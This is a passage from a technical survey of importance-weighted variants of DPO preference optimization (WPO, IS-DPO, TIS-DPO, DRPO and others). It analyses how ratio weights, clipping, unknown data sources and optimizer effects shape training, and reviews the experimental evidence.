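The source's preference for some styles of answer still affects the total weights even when every response in the dataset is distinct, as long responses almost always are. Suppose A, B and C are now styles, each with a million equally likely wordings, and the dataset has 1,000 distinct responses, of which 600 are in style A, 300 in style B and 100 in style C. If the policy gives the styles shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the likelihood of each response is its style's share divided by a million. The total weights of the three styles are then proportional to 600 × 0.2, 300 × 0.3 and 100 × 0.5, which gives shares of 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19, as before.

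The reply is still correct about the 1,000 observed responses, since this is exactly the policy restricted to them. But the observed set over-represents style A, so the restricted policy does too. The gap would close only if the dataset grew to include nearly every wording of every style. For a language model, styles matter more than individual strings, because training on one bulleted answer changes how the model writes others.

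The frequency of each response pair in the data can affect what DPO learns, even with unlimited data and exact optimization. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy too restricted to fit all the preferences. In this example, DPO can raise the probability of a worse response and lower that of a better one, depending on how often each of the three possible pairs occurs.

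A further difficulty for the lookup table is that many datasets, including the UltraFeedback version that Zhou and colleagues used, have about one pair per prompt. Restricted to a single pair, the policy would produce that pair every time, so if every prompt counted equally, every pair would too, as in plain DPO. WPO's unequal weights come from the step that discards failed matches, which makes prompts with likely pairs turn up more often. Real on-policy training would draw all prompts equally often. The importance ratio preserves this balance on average, because its mean over the source's responses to any one prompt is 1:

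$$\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=1$$

The mean likelihood weight has no such fixed value. Without alignment, it is higher for prompts with predictable answers, and alignment corrects this only to the extent that the source's responses resemble the policy's.

### Importance-sampling DPO

IS-DPO is the name that Nguyen and colleagues give to the DPO loss weighted by the importance ratio. Because they take the reference policy as the data source, the denominator is a number that DPO already computes, and the weights cost almost nothing. With $\rho_\theta$ again standing for the ratio of policy to reference probability, the loss is

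$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IS-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y_w,y_l\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w)\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

At the first step the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every weight is 1 and IS-DPO starts as plain DPO. WPO's weights differ from the start. The logarithm of an IS-DPO weight is the sum of the two implicit rewards divided by $\beta$, whereas the DPO loss depends on their difference. With $\beta=0.1$ and implicit rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the weight is $e^0=1$. If the rewards are −0.5 and −1.5 instead, the difference and the DPO loss stay the same, but the weight falls to $e^{-20}$, about two billionths.

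The proof that this loss is unbiased applies the importance-sampling identity to pairs, with the DPO loss as the quantity averaged. "Unbiased" means that the estimates would average out to the on-policy loss over many hypothetical datasets. The estimate from any one dataset can still be far off.

This proof requires the two policies to give nonzero probability to the same responses, but Ackermann and colleagues require only that the source can produce every response the policy can. They note that language models always meet this condition because the softmax function that produces their token probabilities never outputs zero. This holds for the model's full distribution, but common sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens or sharpen the distribution, and then the model's unmodified probability is no longer the right denominator. Ackermann and colleagues avoided this by sampling their training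 pairs at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues show that when the condition fails, the weighted average omits any response the source cannot produce. In the three-response example, if the source never produced C, the estimate for any quantity $f$ would be $0.2f(A)+0.3f(B)$, without the $0.5f(C)$ term.

### Capping the ratio

Ratios for long responses vary so much that nobody uses them untouched. Nguyen and colleagues state in their abstract that they clip the ratio to a maximum value, which would mean taking the smaller of the ratio and a limit $\epsilon$:

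$$w=\min\big(\rho_\theta(x,y_w)\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l),\;\epsilon\big)$$

The formula in the paper has "max" where this one has "min". As printed, it would raise every weight below $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ and leave the larger ones unchanged. The paper's tests of different limits fit a cap instead, since it reports that a higher $\epsilon$ allows larger updates and that one set too high lets a few heavily weighted samples dominate. The "max" is almost certainly a misprint, but code that followed it would implement a different method.

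The best limit in the paper's tests was $\log\epsilon=1$, which caps the weights at about 2.7. In the three-response example, the pair weights are 0.33 for A with B, 1.67 for A with C and 5 for B with C. The cap lowers only the weight for B with C, so those pairs get 34% of the total weight instead of the correct 48%. The printed formula would instead raise the first two weights to 2.7, and the share of B with C would be 19%.

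A cap therefore increases stability but introduces bias. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) analyzes this tradeoff for reinforcement learning on single tokens, with the ratio clipped to between $1-c$ and $1+c$. A token's weighted frequency can then differ from its frequency in the data by at most the fraction $c$. Clipping leaves the rest of the gap between the data and the policy uncorrected, and setting $c=0$ removes the correction entirely.

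In all their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues weighted pairs almost equally. They raised the ratio to the power 0.001, so a pair with a ratio of one million counts only 1.4% more than a pair with a ratio of 1. They also replaced the source's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% source and 10% current policy, which keeps the ratio below 10 before the power is applied. Their results are therefore weak evidence for weighting by the exact ratio, whatever they show about nearly flat weights.

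### Other ratios under the same name

Several other methods use the language of importance sampling but divide by something else. The earliest is Maximum Preference Optimization, from *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2023). It treats a stored pair as a choice between two options. Because both responses are always present in the data, it models the data as coming from a process that picks each with probability 1/2, and this 1/2 is the denominator. The numerator is the policy's probability of the chosen response divided by the sum of its probabilities for the two. If the policy gives the two responses probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, its choice probability for the first is 0.625 and the ratio is 1.25. Probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.0003 give the same ratio. The method therefore corrects for the choice within a pair but not for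 how the pairs were selected.

TIS-DPO weights single tokens. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, start from the observation that even a preferred response contains some poor tokens. Their target distribution is an imaginary ideal dataset in which every next token has the same expected reward, so the current policy is not what they are trying to imitate. To estimate a token's weight they use two auxiliary models, one biased toward high-reward text ($\pi^+$) and one toward low-reward text ($\pi^-$):

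$$w_t=k\,\Big(\frac{p_t^+}{p_t^-}\Big)^{\mu}$$

Here $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the token, and $k$ and $\mu$ are constants ($\mu$ no longer means the data source). The constant $\mu$ is positive for preferred responses and negative for dispreferred ones. Liu and colleagues also clip the ratio at a lower and an upper limit. With $k=1$ and $\mu=\pm1$, a token to which $\pi^+$ gives 0.4 and $\pi^-$ gives 0.2 has a weight of 2 in a preferred response and 0.5 in a dispreferred one. The denominator is the low-reward model's probability, and the data source's probability does not appear in the estimate. These weights multiply each token's log ratio inside the sigmoid, while the weights in WPO and IS-DPO multiply the loss of the whole pair. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of making the two auxiliary models, and the best was to train one with ordinary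 DPO and the other with DPO on reversed labels.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio of a response's likelihood under the policy to its likelihood, known or estimated, under the data source. Its method, DRPO, estimates how often the policy's responses would beat the source's. This could be done by sampling from the policy and having a preference model predict the winners, or by reweighting the recorded labels by the ratio. DRPO combines these approaches by taking the preference model's predictions and adding the ratio-weighted average of that model's errors on the recorded labels. The estimate is consistent if either the preference model or the ratio is correct, because a correct preference model's errors average to zero even when the ratio is wrong, and a correct ratio makes the added term cancel the preference model's errors.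 Since only one side of each comparison has to come from the policy, the weight is a single ratio rather than a product of two. The drawback is that DRPO, unlike DPO, samples from the policy during training.

| Method | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| WPO | Policy's likelihood of both responses | None |
| IS-DPO | Policy's likelihood of both responses | Reference policy's likelihood of both |
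| Maximum Preference Optimization | Policy's choice within the stored pair | 1/2 |
| TIS-DPO | High-reward model's token probability | Low-reward model's token probability |
| DRPO | Policy's likelihood of one response | Data source's likelihood of it, known or estimated |

### When the denominator is unknown

The case for the ratio is strongest when a developer has generated the pairs with a known model. Ackermann and colleagues say that this is usual in practice, but they list the need for the source's probabilities as a limitation of their method. These probabilities are often unavailable for public preference data. For UltraFeedback, the exact denominator is an average over 17 models and many hidden instructions. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses UltraFeedback as its example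 of an unknown source because outsiders cannot obtain the token scores of proprietary models such as GPT-4.

Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless trained IS-DPO on UltraFeedback and divided by the probabilities of their own reference policy, a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B that wrote none of the responses. Weighting data from a source $\mu$ in this way gives an average over responses in proportion to

$$\mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

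which is the policy's distribution only if $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At the first step all the weights are 1, exactly as they would be if the model had written the data itself. Suppose the policy in the three-response example is also the reference policy, at the start of training. IS-DPO leaves the shares at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, while likelihood weighting moves them to 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19, closer to the policy's 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. On data from other models, dividing by the reference policy corrects for how far training has moved the policy and ignores the gap that was there from the beginning. For their other dialogue dataset, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons, Nguyen and colleagues first fine-tuned on the preferred responses, which narrows this gap.

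Knowing the source may not be enough to compute the exact ratio for a pair, because the product of two ratios assumes that the pair consists of two independent samples. In the SimPO experiments of Meng and colleagues, a ranking model picked the best and worst of five responses, so the chance that a given pair entered the data also depended on the other three. The exact ratio would need a term for this selection.

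Ackermann and colleagues concede that treating the source as uniform, which gives WPO's weights, may be reasonable when the source is unknown. A literally uniform source would produce mostly gibberish, so the assumption is more plausible as a claim about only the responses in the dataset. UltraFeedback's responses come from 17 models of very different quality and style, so no one kind of answer should be much more common than the others. How closely this holds is an open question, but it holds better than it would for a dataset from a single model.

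The alternative is to estimate the denominator. When no suitable model of the source is available, Xu and colleagues fine-tune one on the stored responses. Small errors compound over a long response. If the fitted model overstates every token's probability by 1%, its probability for a 200-token response is too high by a factor of about 7, and the product of the probabilities for two such responses is too high by a factor of more than 50.

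A classifier can estimate the ratio without either probability. If it is trained to distinguish the policy's responses from the stored ones, with equal numbers of each, its odds that a response came from the policy approximate the ratio. For example, a response that it assigns to the policy with 80% confidence gets a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The classifier needs samples from the policy, and new ones as the policy changes. In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of such ratios across the sciences, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice between known probabilities and learned ratios depends on what researchers can access, not on their taste in methods. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses both a policy-to-reference ratio and a density ratio from a classifier. The widest clipping range in its sensitivity test is 0.7 to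 about 1.43.

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, uses no denominator. It splits the preference data into separate parts, trains a DPO-style policy on each, and combines the policies so that a response gets high probability only if every policy gives it high probability. When prompts and responses are finite in number and the method treats each one separately, Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well, without knowing the data source. PEPO needs extra computation at generation time. Exact sampling draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, so an answer takes more attempts when the policies differ more on a prompt.

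## The case that weights help by restraining training

Because of length normalization, caps and wrong denominators, the weights used in practice only roughly match those either derivation calls for. If they still improve DPO, the reason may simply be that they shrink later updates. DPO tends to reach its best quality early and then decline, so smaller later updates could help even if the weights don't give a better estimate of the on-policy loss. Nguyen and colleagues give the most developed version of this argument, which starts from a KL penalty implicit in the DPO loss.

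### The squared term and the KL penalty

RLHF subtracts its KL penalty explicitly. DPO has only the constant $\beta$ inside the loss, and the penalty becomes visible when one expands the loss around the start of training. Let $\Delta=\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the pair's log ratios. It is zero at the first step, and near zero

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\Delta^2$$

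The term in $\Delta$ favours ranking the preferred response higher. The squared term penalizes a large difference in either direction, regardless of which response is labelled preferred. The approximation is good while $\beta\Delta$ is small. At $\beta\Delta=0.5$, the exact loss is 0.4741 and the approximation gives 0.4744.

Whether the squared term acts as a KL penalty depends on who wrote the responses. Write $\ell(y)$ for $\log\rho_\theta(x,y)$ and suppose both responses come independently from a distribution $q$. With the responses held fixed, the average gradient of half the squared difference is

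$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ell(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ell(y)\big]\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

If $q$ is the current policy, the last factor is zero, because a policy's probabilities always add up to one. The rest is twice the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Relative to the first-order term, the KL penalty has weight $\beta$, as in the RLHF objective.

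If the reference policy wrote the responses, the last factor is zero only at the start. The average of $\ell$ is then $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, so the second part of the gradient lowers the probability of every response in the data, preferred or not, and does so more strongly as the policy moves away from the reference. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that probability moves to unlabelled responses. This overstates the effect, because the first part raises the probability of responses that have become less probable. If training has made every stored response $e^{10}$ times less probable, the two parts cancel exactly. But the squared term is then zero too, so a policy can move almost all its probability away from the data without any penalty. This cannot happen with on-policy data, because a policy's own responses cannot all be less probable than they were under the reference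 policy.

Importance ratios restore the KL gradient, provided that they have no cap and that the reference policy wrote the data.

### A problem with four actions

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the failure with a bandit, a one-step decision problem with a fixed set of actions. The reference policy chooses actions A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. They compared the directions of the squared term's gradient and the KL gradient at values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1, where a smaller $\beta$ lets the learned policy move further from the reference. Without weights, the directions diverged quickly as $\beta$ fell, and at times they were opposed. Weighting by importance ratios kept them closely aligned across the whole range.

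The optimal policy has a simple formula, so one can work out the comparison there by hand, and also for plain likelihood weights:

| $\beta$ | No weights | Likelihood weights | Importance ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.04 | 1.00 | 1 |

*Cosine similarity between the squared term's gradient and the KL gradient at the optimal policy, with one adjustable score per action. A value of 1 means the same direction.*

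At $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy gives B a probability of 97%. A's probability has dropped from 50% to 3.3%. The KL penalty would raise it, but the unweighted squared term lowers it further, because that term pulls all the log ratios toward their average over the data. C and D have each become about 2,300 times less probable, which puts A's log ratio above that average.

Likelihood weights do almost as well as the ratio once the policy has moved far, so the argument also lends some support to WPO. That support is limited because the reference policy here gives every action at least a 10% chance, whereas a language model spreads its probability over an enormous number of responses. Length normalization also makes WPO's actual weights much flatter than the likelihoods in this example.

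### When both responses become less likely

The second argument for restraint concerns pairs that gradually drop out of training. Under DPO, both responses in a pair often lose probability. Liu and colleagues saw the implicit rewards of both preferred and dispreferred summaries decline. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to DPO penalizing the correct passages in dispreferred responses along with the errors.

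Suppose the average log probability per token falls from −0.7 to −1.0 for both responses in a pair. WPO's weight without alignment is the exponential of the sum of the two averages, so it falls by 45%, from $e^{-1.4}\approx0.25$ to $e^{-2.0}\approx0.14$. IS-DPO's weight falls far more. If the responses have 50 tokens each and −0.7 was their average under the reference policy, each log ratio falls from 0 to −15. The pair's weight then falls from 1 to $e^{-30}$, about $10^{-13}$, which effectively removes the pair from training.

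Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio did decline during training. They describe this as early stopping without a validation set, because fewer and fewer pairs contribute and the policy stops changing before it over-optimizes. Their formal argument concerns responses to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Language models give every response some probability, so in practice the effect has to come from very small ratios.

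Two results from Zhou and colleagues fit poorly with the idea that weighting helps only by making the weights smaller. First, sampled alignment cancels the decline in the weight when the policy has merely become less certain everywhere, yet the aligned weights had the higher win rate on Mistral. Second, using only the dispreferred response's weight did about as well as using the product of both weights, while using only the preferred response's weight did worse than the product and, in most settings, worse than plain DPO. Both single-response weights shrink when both responses lose probability, so shrinkage alone can't explain why only one of them helped. The results are still consistent with a narrower explanation, that the damage comes from continuing to push down responses that are already improbable.

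### What IS-DPO did in experiments

For their controlled test, Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarize Reddit posts. A gold reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B labelled the training pairs and compared the trained models' summaries with the preferred ones in the data. This gold model had matched 75.2% of held-out preference labels. Each method ran for two epochs, with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1.

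At $\beta=0.01$, DPO peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined as its KL divergence grew. Two variants did the same, one with an added supervised loss on the preferred responses (RPO) and one with a length penalty. IS-DPO settled at a root KL of about 5.5, and its win rate stayed flat or kept improving. Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which has a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy, also avoided the decline. Because χPO does not reweight the data, this is good evidence that weights help by restraining training.

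At $\beta=0.1$, however, IS-DPO moved further from the reference policy than the other methods did, and it had the best win rate there too, so its weights do more than restrain training. The figure of 5.5 is a little uncertain because the paper's formula for estimating the KL divergence has one ratio inverted and, as printed, would add a second, much larger divergence. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute value.

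The dialogue experiments used one epoch at $\beta=0.05$:

| Method | HH, reward model | HH, GPT judge | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | **6.85%** | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | **84.6%** | **74.0%** | 6.33% | **5.44** |

*HH stands for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons. The models in the last two columns trained on UltraFeedback. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions with answers scored from 1 to 10.*

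IS-DPO beat DPO by about three points on the Helpful and Harmless data, according to both judges. The GPT comparison used 256 prompts, which gives a single win rate a standard error of nearly three points, so the agreement between the judges is stronger evidence than either gap. On AlpacaEval 2, χPO beat IS-DPO, but scores near 6% on 805 instructions have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the order of DPO, IS-DPO and χPO could easily change. The MT-Bench lead of 0.05 is smaller than the variation of up to 0.1 that Zhou and colleagues saw when GPT-4 graded the same answers twice. The evidence for IS-DPO is strongest in summarization with a gold reward model and weak on UltraFeedback, where the denominator is also wrong.

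### Longer training

If weights prevent over-optimization, performance should not degrade over extra epochs of weighted training. Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral on UltraFeedback for five epochs with each method, using the same hyperparameters. DPO's scores fell sharply after the second epoch, while WPO's held steady. Even DPO's best epoch scored below WPO on AlpacaEval 2, so they conclude that WPO reaches a better solution and doesn't only avoid the later decline.

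That conclusion depends on how often they evaluated the models, which was only at the end of each epoch. In the over-optimization experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, weakly regularized runs often peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch, and $\beta=0.01$ is weak regularization. DPO may therefore have produced a better checkpoint before the first evaluation.

Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, found that both DPO and WPO got worse with longer training in their summarization experiments with Pythia-1B. They therefore stopped both after 100,000 samples, about 36% of their 278,496 pairs. This means WPO declined within a single pass through the data. They suggest overfitting to the training prompts as a possible cause but did not test it.

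The two experiments differ in many ways. Ackermann and colleagues used a much smaller model, $\beta=0.1$, weights without alignment, and pairs sampled from the model that training started from. Small models over-optimize more readily, which may account for part of the disagreement. The difference in data is a more interesting possible explanation. UltraFeedback contains many responses that the policy is unlikely to produce even at the first step, and WPO can reduce their influence immediately. When the responses come from the model itself, WPO has less to filter out and depends on the weights declining gradually, which did not stop the deterioration in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment.

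### Ratio correction and clipping in online training

Online reinforcement learning offers a cleaner way to separate correction from restraint. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt, scores them against one another, and usually makes a few updates before sampling again. Each token contributes the gradient

$$\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}\cdot A_t\cdot r_t\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

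where $A_t$ measures how much better the answer scored than its group, and $r_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when sampled. The ratio has two jobs. As a multiplier it corrects for stale data. It also determines $\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}$, which becomes zero once an update has already moved the token far enough in the intended direction.

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the ratio's correction and clipping separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, for 300 steps with two updates per batch. Setting the correction multiplier to 1 made almost no difference, but removing the clipping made training unstable. The correction was also unnecessary in three variants of GRPO. One of them, Dr. GRPO,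 remained stable without clipping as well, probably because its updates are smaller. It ended at a reward of 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the full method.

They also tried fully on-policy training, with one update per batch. The ratio is then always 1, so clipping never takes effect. GRPO eventually collapsed in this setting. On-policy data alone did not keep training stable, which weakens the assumption that imitating such data would be enough to stabilize DPO.

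The result only partly carries over to offline DPO. Zhang and colleagues used data that were at most a few updates old, where leaving out the correction introduces little bias. They expect the correction to matter more as data get staler, and DPO's pairs may come from different models altogether. IS-DPO's cap also works differently from GRPO's clipping, which stops the update for a token that has moved too far. A pair at the cap keeps training at 2.7 times the normal weight. The low end of IS-DPO's weights is more like clipping, because a pair that has lost probability almost stops contributing.

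Their own replacement for clipping drops answers whose average log probability per token is above −0.15, a typical token probability of about 0.86. Unaligned WPO would weight these answers most heavily, so likelihood weights should not all be treated alike. Dropping the least likely answers too brought no benefit, although such answers are rare among those the policy has just written and common in an offline dataset.

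### What the optimizer cancels

Smaller weights do not necessarily mean smaller updates. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides a running average of the gradient, $m$, by the root of a running average of its square, $v$:

$$\text{update}=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, typically $10^{-8}$. Multiplying every gradient by 0.14 multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by 0.14, which leaves the update the same, so a low weight shared by all pairs does not restrain training.

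Adam cancels much, but not all, of the effect of a weight that declines during training, because $v$ usually averages over about a thousand steps and $m$ over about ten. One epoch on UltraFeedback takes about 490 steps in the Mistral experiments. If the weights fell steadily by 45% over that time for every pair, the last updates would be a little over a quarter smaller than without the decline. IS-DPO's weights can fall so far that gradients become small even compared with $\epsilon$, and training then stops.

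If WPO has a large effect, most of it must come from differences in weight between pairs. These differences change the direction of the update, which Adam cannot undo. WPO could still help by restraining training if it reduces the weight of the pairs that have lost the most probability and leaves the rest at nearly full weight. But this explanation is hard to distinguish from the original claim that likely pairs deserve more weight, since both predict that it matters which pairs are downweighted.

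### The missing controls

Three inexpensive experiments could distinguish between these explanations. One would shuffle WPO's weights among the pairs in each batch. This would preserve the weights' average, spread and decline over time, but remove the link between a pair's weight and its likelihood. If shuffled weights did as well as real ones, a pair's own likelihood would be irrelevant. Another would train plain DPO with its learning rate lowered at each step to match the size of WPO's updates. A third would compare DPO and WPO checkpoints at the same KL divergence, with evaluations several times per epoch.

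Nobody appears to have published these controls for WPO or IS-DPO. The learning rate matters especially because *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested rates from $5\times10^{-8}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ and found that both standard DPO and its weighted variant were highly sensitive to the rate. Zhou and colleagues used the same rate for DPO and WPO, which is fair only if both methods do best at that rate.

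Researchers have run similar tests on related methods. Liu and colleagues found that random token weights did worse than constant ones. When Zhang and colleagues dropped answers at random, at the same rate as their likelihood rule did, training collapsed within 100 steps.

Dutulescu and colleagues ran the most informative comparison. Their method uses gradients to identify tokens in a dispreferred response that resemble preferred behaviour, and reduces the penalty on them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at $\beta=0.002$, where plain DPO lost almost all its performance. Over 11 benchmarks, the model averaged 47.8% with their weights, 45.7% with a constant weight of 0.489 on every dispreferred token, and 44.5% with random weights. The starting model scored 39.9%, so the constant weight achieved about three-quarters of the improvement. This supports the case for restraint, but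 WPO cannot restrain training in the same way. A constant on only the dispreferred response changes the balance between raising the probability of preferred responses and lowering that of dispreferred ones, and Adam does not cancel that change. WPO and IS-DPO multiply both sides of a pair by the same number, which leaves the balance within the pair unchanged.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) weighted training responses by human preference and tested the weights with a proper shuffle. For each of four combinations of model and dataset, it randomly reassigned the existing weights among responses to the same prompt ten times. The real weights improved the model's ranking of preferred responses more than any of the forty shuffles did. For WPO, the shuffle would have to move weights between prompts, because UltraFeedback has about one pair per prompt. Each of Zhou and colleagues'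 Mistral runs took about an hour and a half on eight H100 processors, so ten shuffled runs would take about 15 hours.

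## Whether weighting improves the implicit reward model

Both derivations of the weights imply that weighting has a benefit besides restraint. If stored pairs count in proportion to how often the policy would produce them, the implicit reward should become more accurate on the responses the policy now produces. Whether this happens depends on how well the model can fit the preferences.

### Covariate shift

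*Covariate shift* occurs when the inputs a model receives in use follow a different distribution from those in its training data, while the relation between input and output stays the same. In preference learning, the input is a prompt with two responses and the output is the label. As the policy changes, it generates different responses, but the labellers' preferences stay the same.

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) derived the best weights from the importance-sampling identity. Shimodaira also showed that, with plentiful data, equal weights are optimal if the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation exactly.

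Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof, which carries over to preferences. Let $p_*$ be the true probability that one response beats another and $p_\theta$ the model's estimate. For any given pair, the expected loss of the model exceeds that of the truth by

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_*\,\|\,p_\theta)\ge 0$$

A model that matches $p_*$ everywhere has the lowest possible loss on each pair, so it also minimizes the weighted loss for any choice of positive weights.

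If the model can't match the true reward everywhere, the weights influence where it makes errors. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, mention the simplest case, a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose the true reward depends only on a response's length and is highest for medium-length responses. The data source produces mostly short responses and the current policy mostly long ones.

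| Length in words | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Share in the data | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share under the policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Importance ratio | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A reward model that can only draw a straight line has to decide whether longer is better or worse. Fitting it by least squares gives a different answer for each kind of weight:

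| Weights | Slope per 100 words | Error on the source's responses | Error on the policy's responses | Policy's pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.37 | 2.58 | 3.65 | 25% |
| Policy likelihood | 0 | 2.82 | 2.82 | 50% |
| Importance ratio | −0.37 | 3.65 | 2.58 | 75% |

*Errors are mean squared errors. The last column leaves out pairs with equal true rewards and counts a tied prediction as half correct.*

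Weighting by the ratio moves the error from the policy's responses to the source's. Likelihood weights move it half as far, and in this example they produce a flat line, which cannot rank the responses. A parabola would pass through all five points, so its fit would be the same under any of the three weightings.

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) point out in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that overly complex models have huge variance on limited data, so in practice one must choose a model of intermediate complexity rather than one complex enough to fit everything. Researchers usually make that choice by testing on held-out data, but covariate shift biases this test too. It also biases any test of weighted DPO that measures accuracy on held-out stored pairs. In the example, the line fitted with importance ratios ranks only 25% of the data source's pairs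 correctly, so a held-out test would reject it even though it works best for the policy.

### The inconsistency argument

Ackermann and colleagues apply this reasoning to the separate reward model in RLHF. They call the usual way of training it *inconsistent*, meaning it would not reach the right answer even with unlimited data. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the data source's pairs and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest expected loss on the current policy's pairs. Collecting more labels brings an unweighted fit closer to $\theta^\circ$. On the current policy's pairs, the expected loss of $\theta^\circ$ is at least that of $\theta^*$, and generally higher once the policy has moved. The reward model's errors then affect the policy's updates. Weighting by the importance ratio makes the fit target $\theta^*$ instead, with an error bound that depends on the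 largest weight.

The argument depends on misspecification: Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true human reward generally lies outside the set of functions their model can represent. If it lay inside, $\theta^\circ$ would already reproduce it, and the shift would do no harm in the limit. They also say that correcting the reward model does not guarantee that training finds the optimal policy.

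Their two-dimensional experiment makes the effect easy to see. Each action is a point in a square, and the true reward varies in waves, with six full periods along one side and nine along the other. The starting policy draws points from a broad normal distribution around the centre. The reward model is a neural network with one hidden layer of four units, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the policy against it.

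At first the reward model ranked pairs accurately. As the policy moved, the reward model's accuracy on pairs sampled from the current policy fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell. After 200,000 samples, Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model on the original labelled data, this time with exact importance ratios. The new model was more accurate near the current policy, so the policy could improve again. After three rounds the policy was close to the optimum, while PPO with the original reward model stagnated.

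This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, under conditions that favour it. Four hidden units cannot represent so many waves, so the misspecification is severe. With only two dimensions and a broad starting distribution, labelled points lie near almost anywhere the policy might move. It is not obvious that either condition holds for a language model.

### A target that moves with the policy

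RLHF keeps the reward model and the policy apart. One can freeze the policy, compute the weights, refit the reward model and then train the policy again. Write $w_\phi$ for the weight that a policy with parameters $\phi$ gives to a pair and $\ell_\theta$ for the loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$. Ackermann and colleagues minimize

$$L(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[w_\phi\,\ell_\theta\big]$$

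over $\theta$ while $\phi$ stays fixed. They would ideally do this after every policy update, but that would take too much computation, so they do it once every 100,000 samples.

In DPO the reward model is the policy, so $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the same parameters. Each step that improves the fit also changes the weights, which changes what counts as a good fit. If the weights are held constant within each step, as in WPO, training does not descend any fixed loss. It can only settle at a policy that is the best fit under the weights that policy produces. The result of Nguyen and colleagues about the KL gradient also treats the weights as constants within a step, because it does not differentiate the ratio.

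In the length example, suppose that the data source is also the reference policy and that training can change only how strongly the policy favors longer responses, so that $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(s\cdot\text{length}/\beta)$, with length in hundreds of words. The implicit reward is then linear in length, with slope $s$. Take $\beta=0.1$ and, for simplicity, a squared loss on reward differences.

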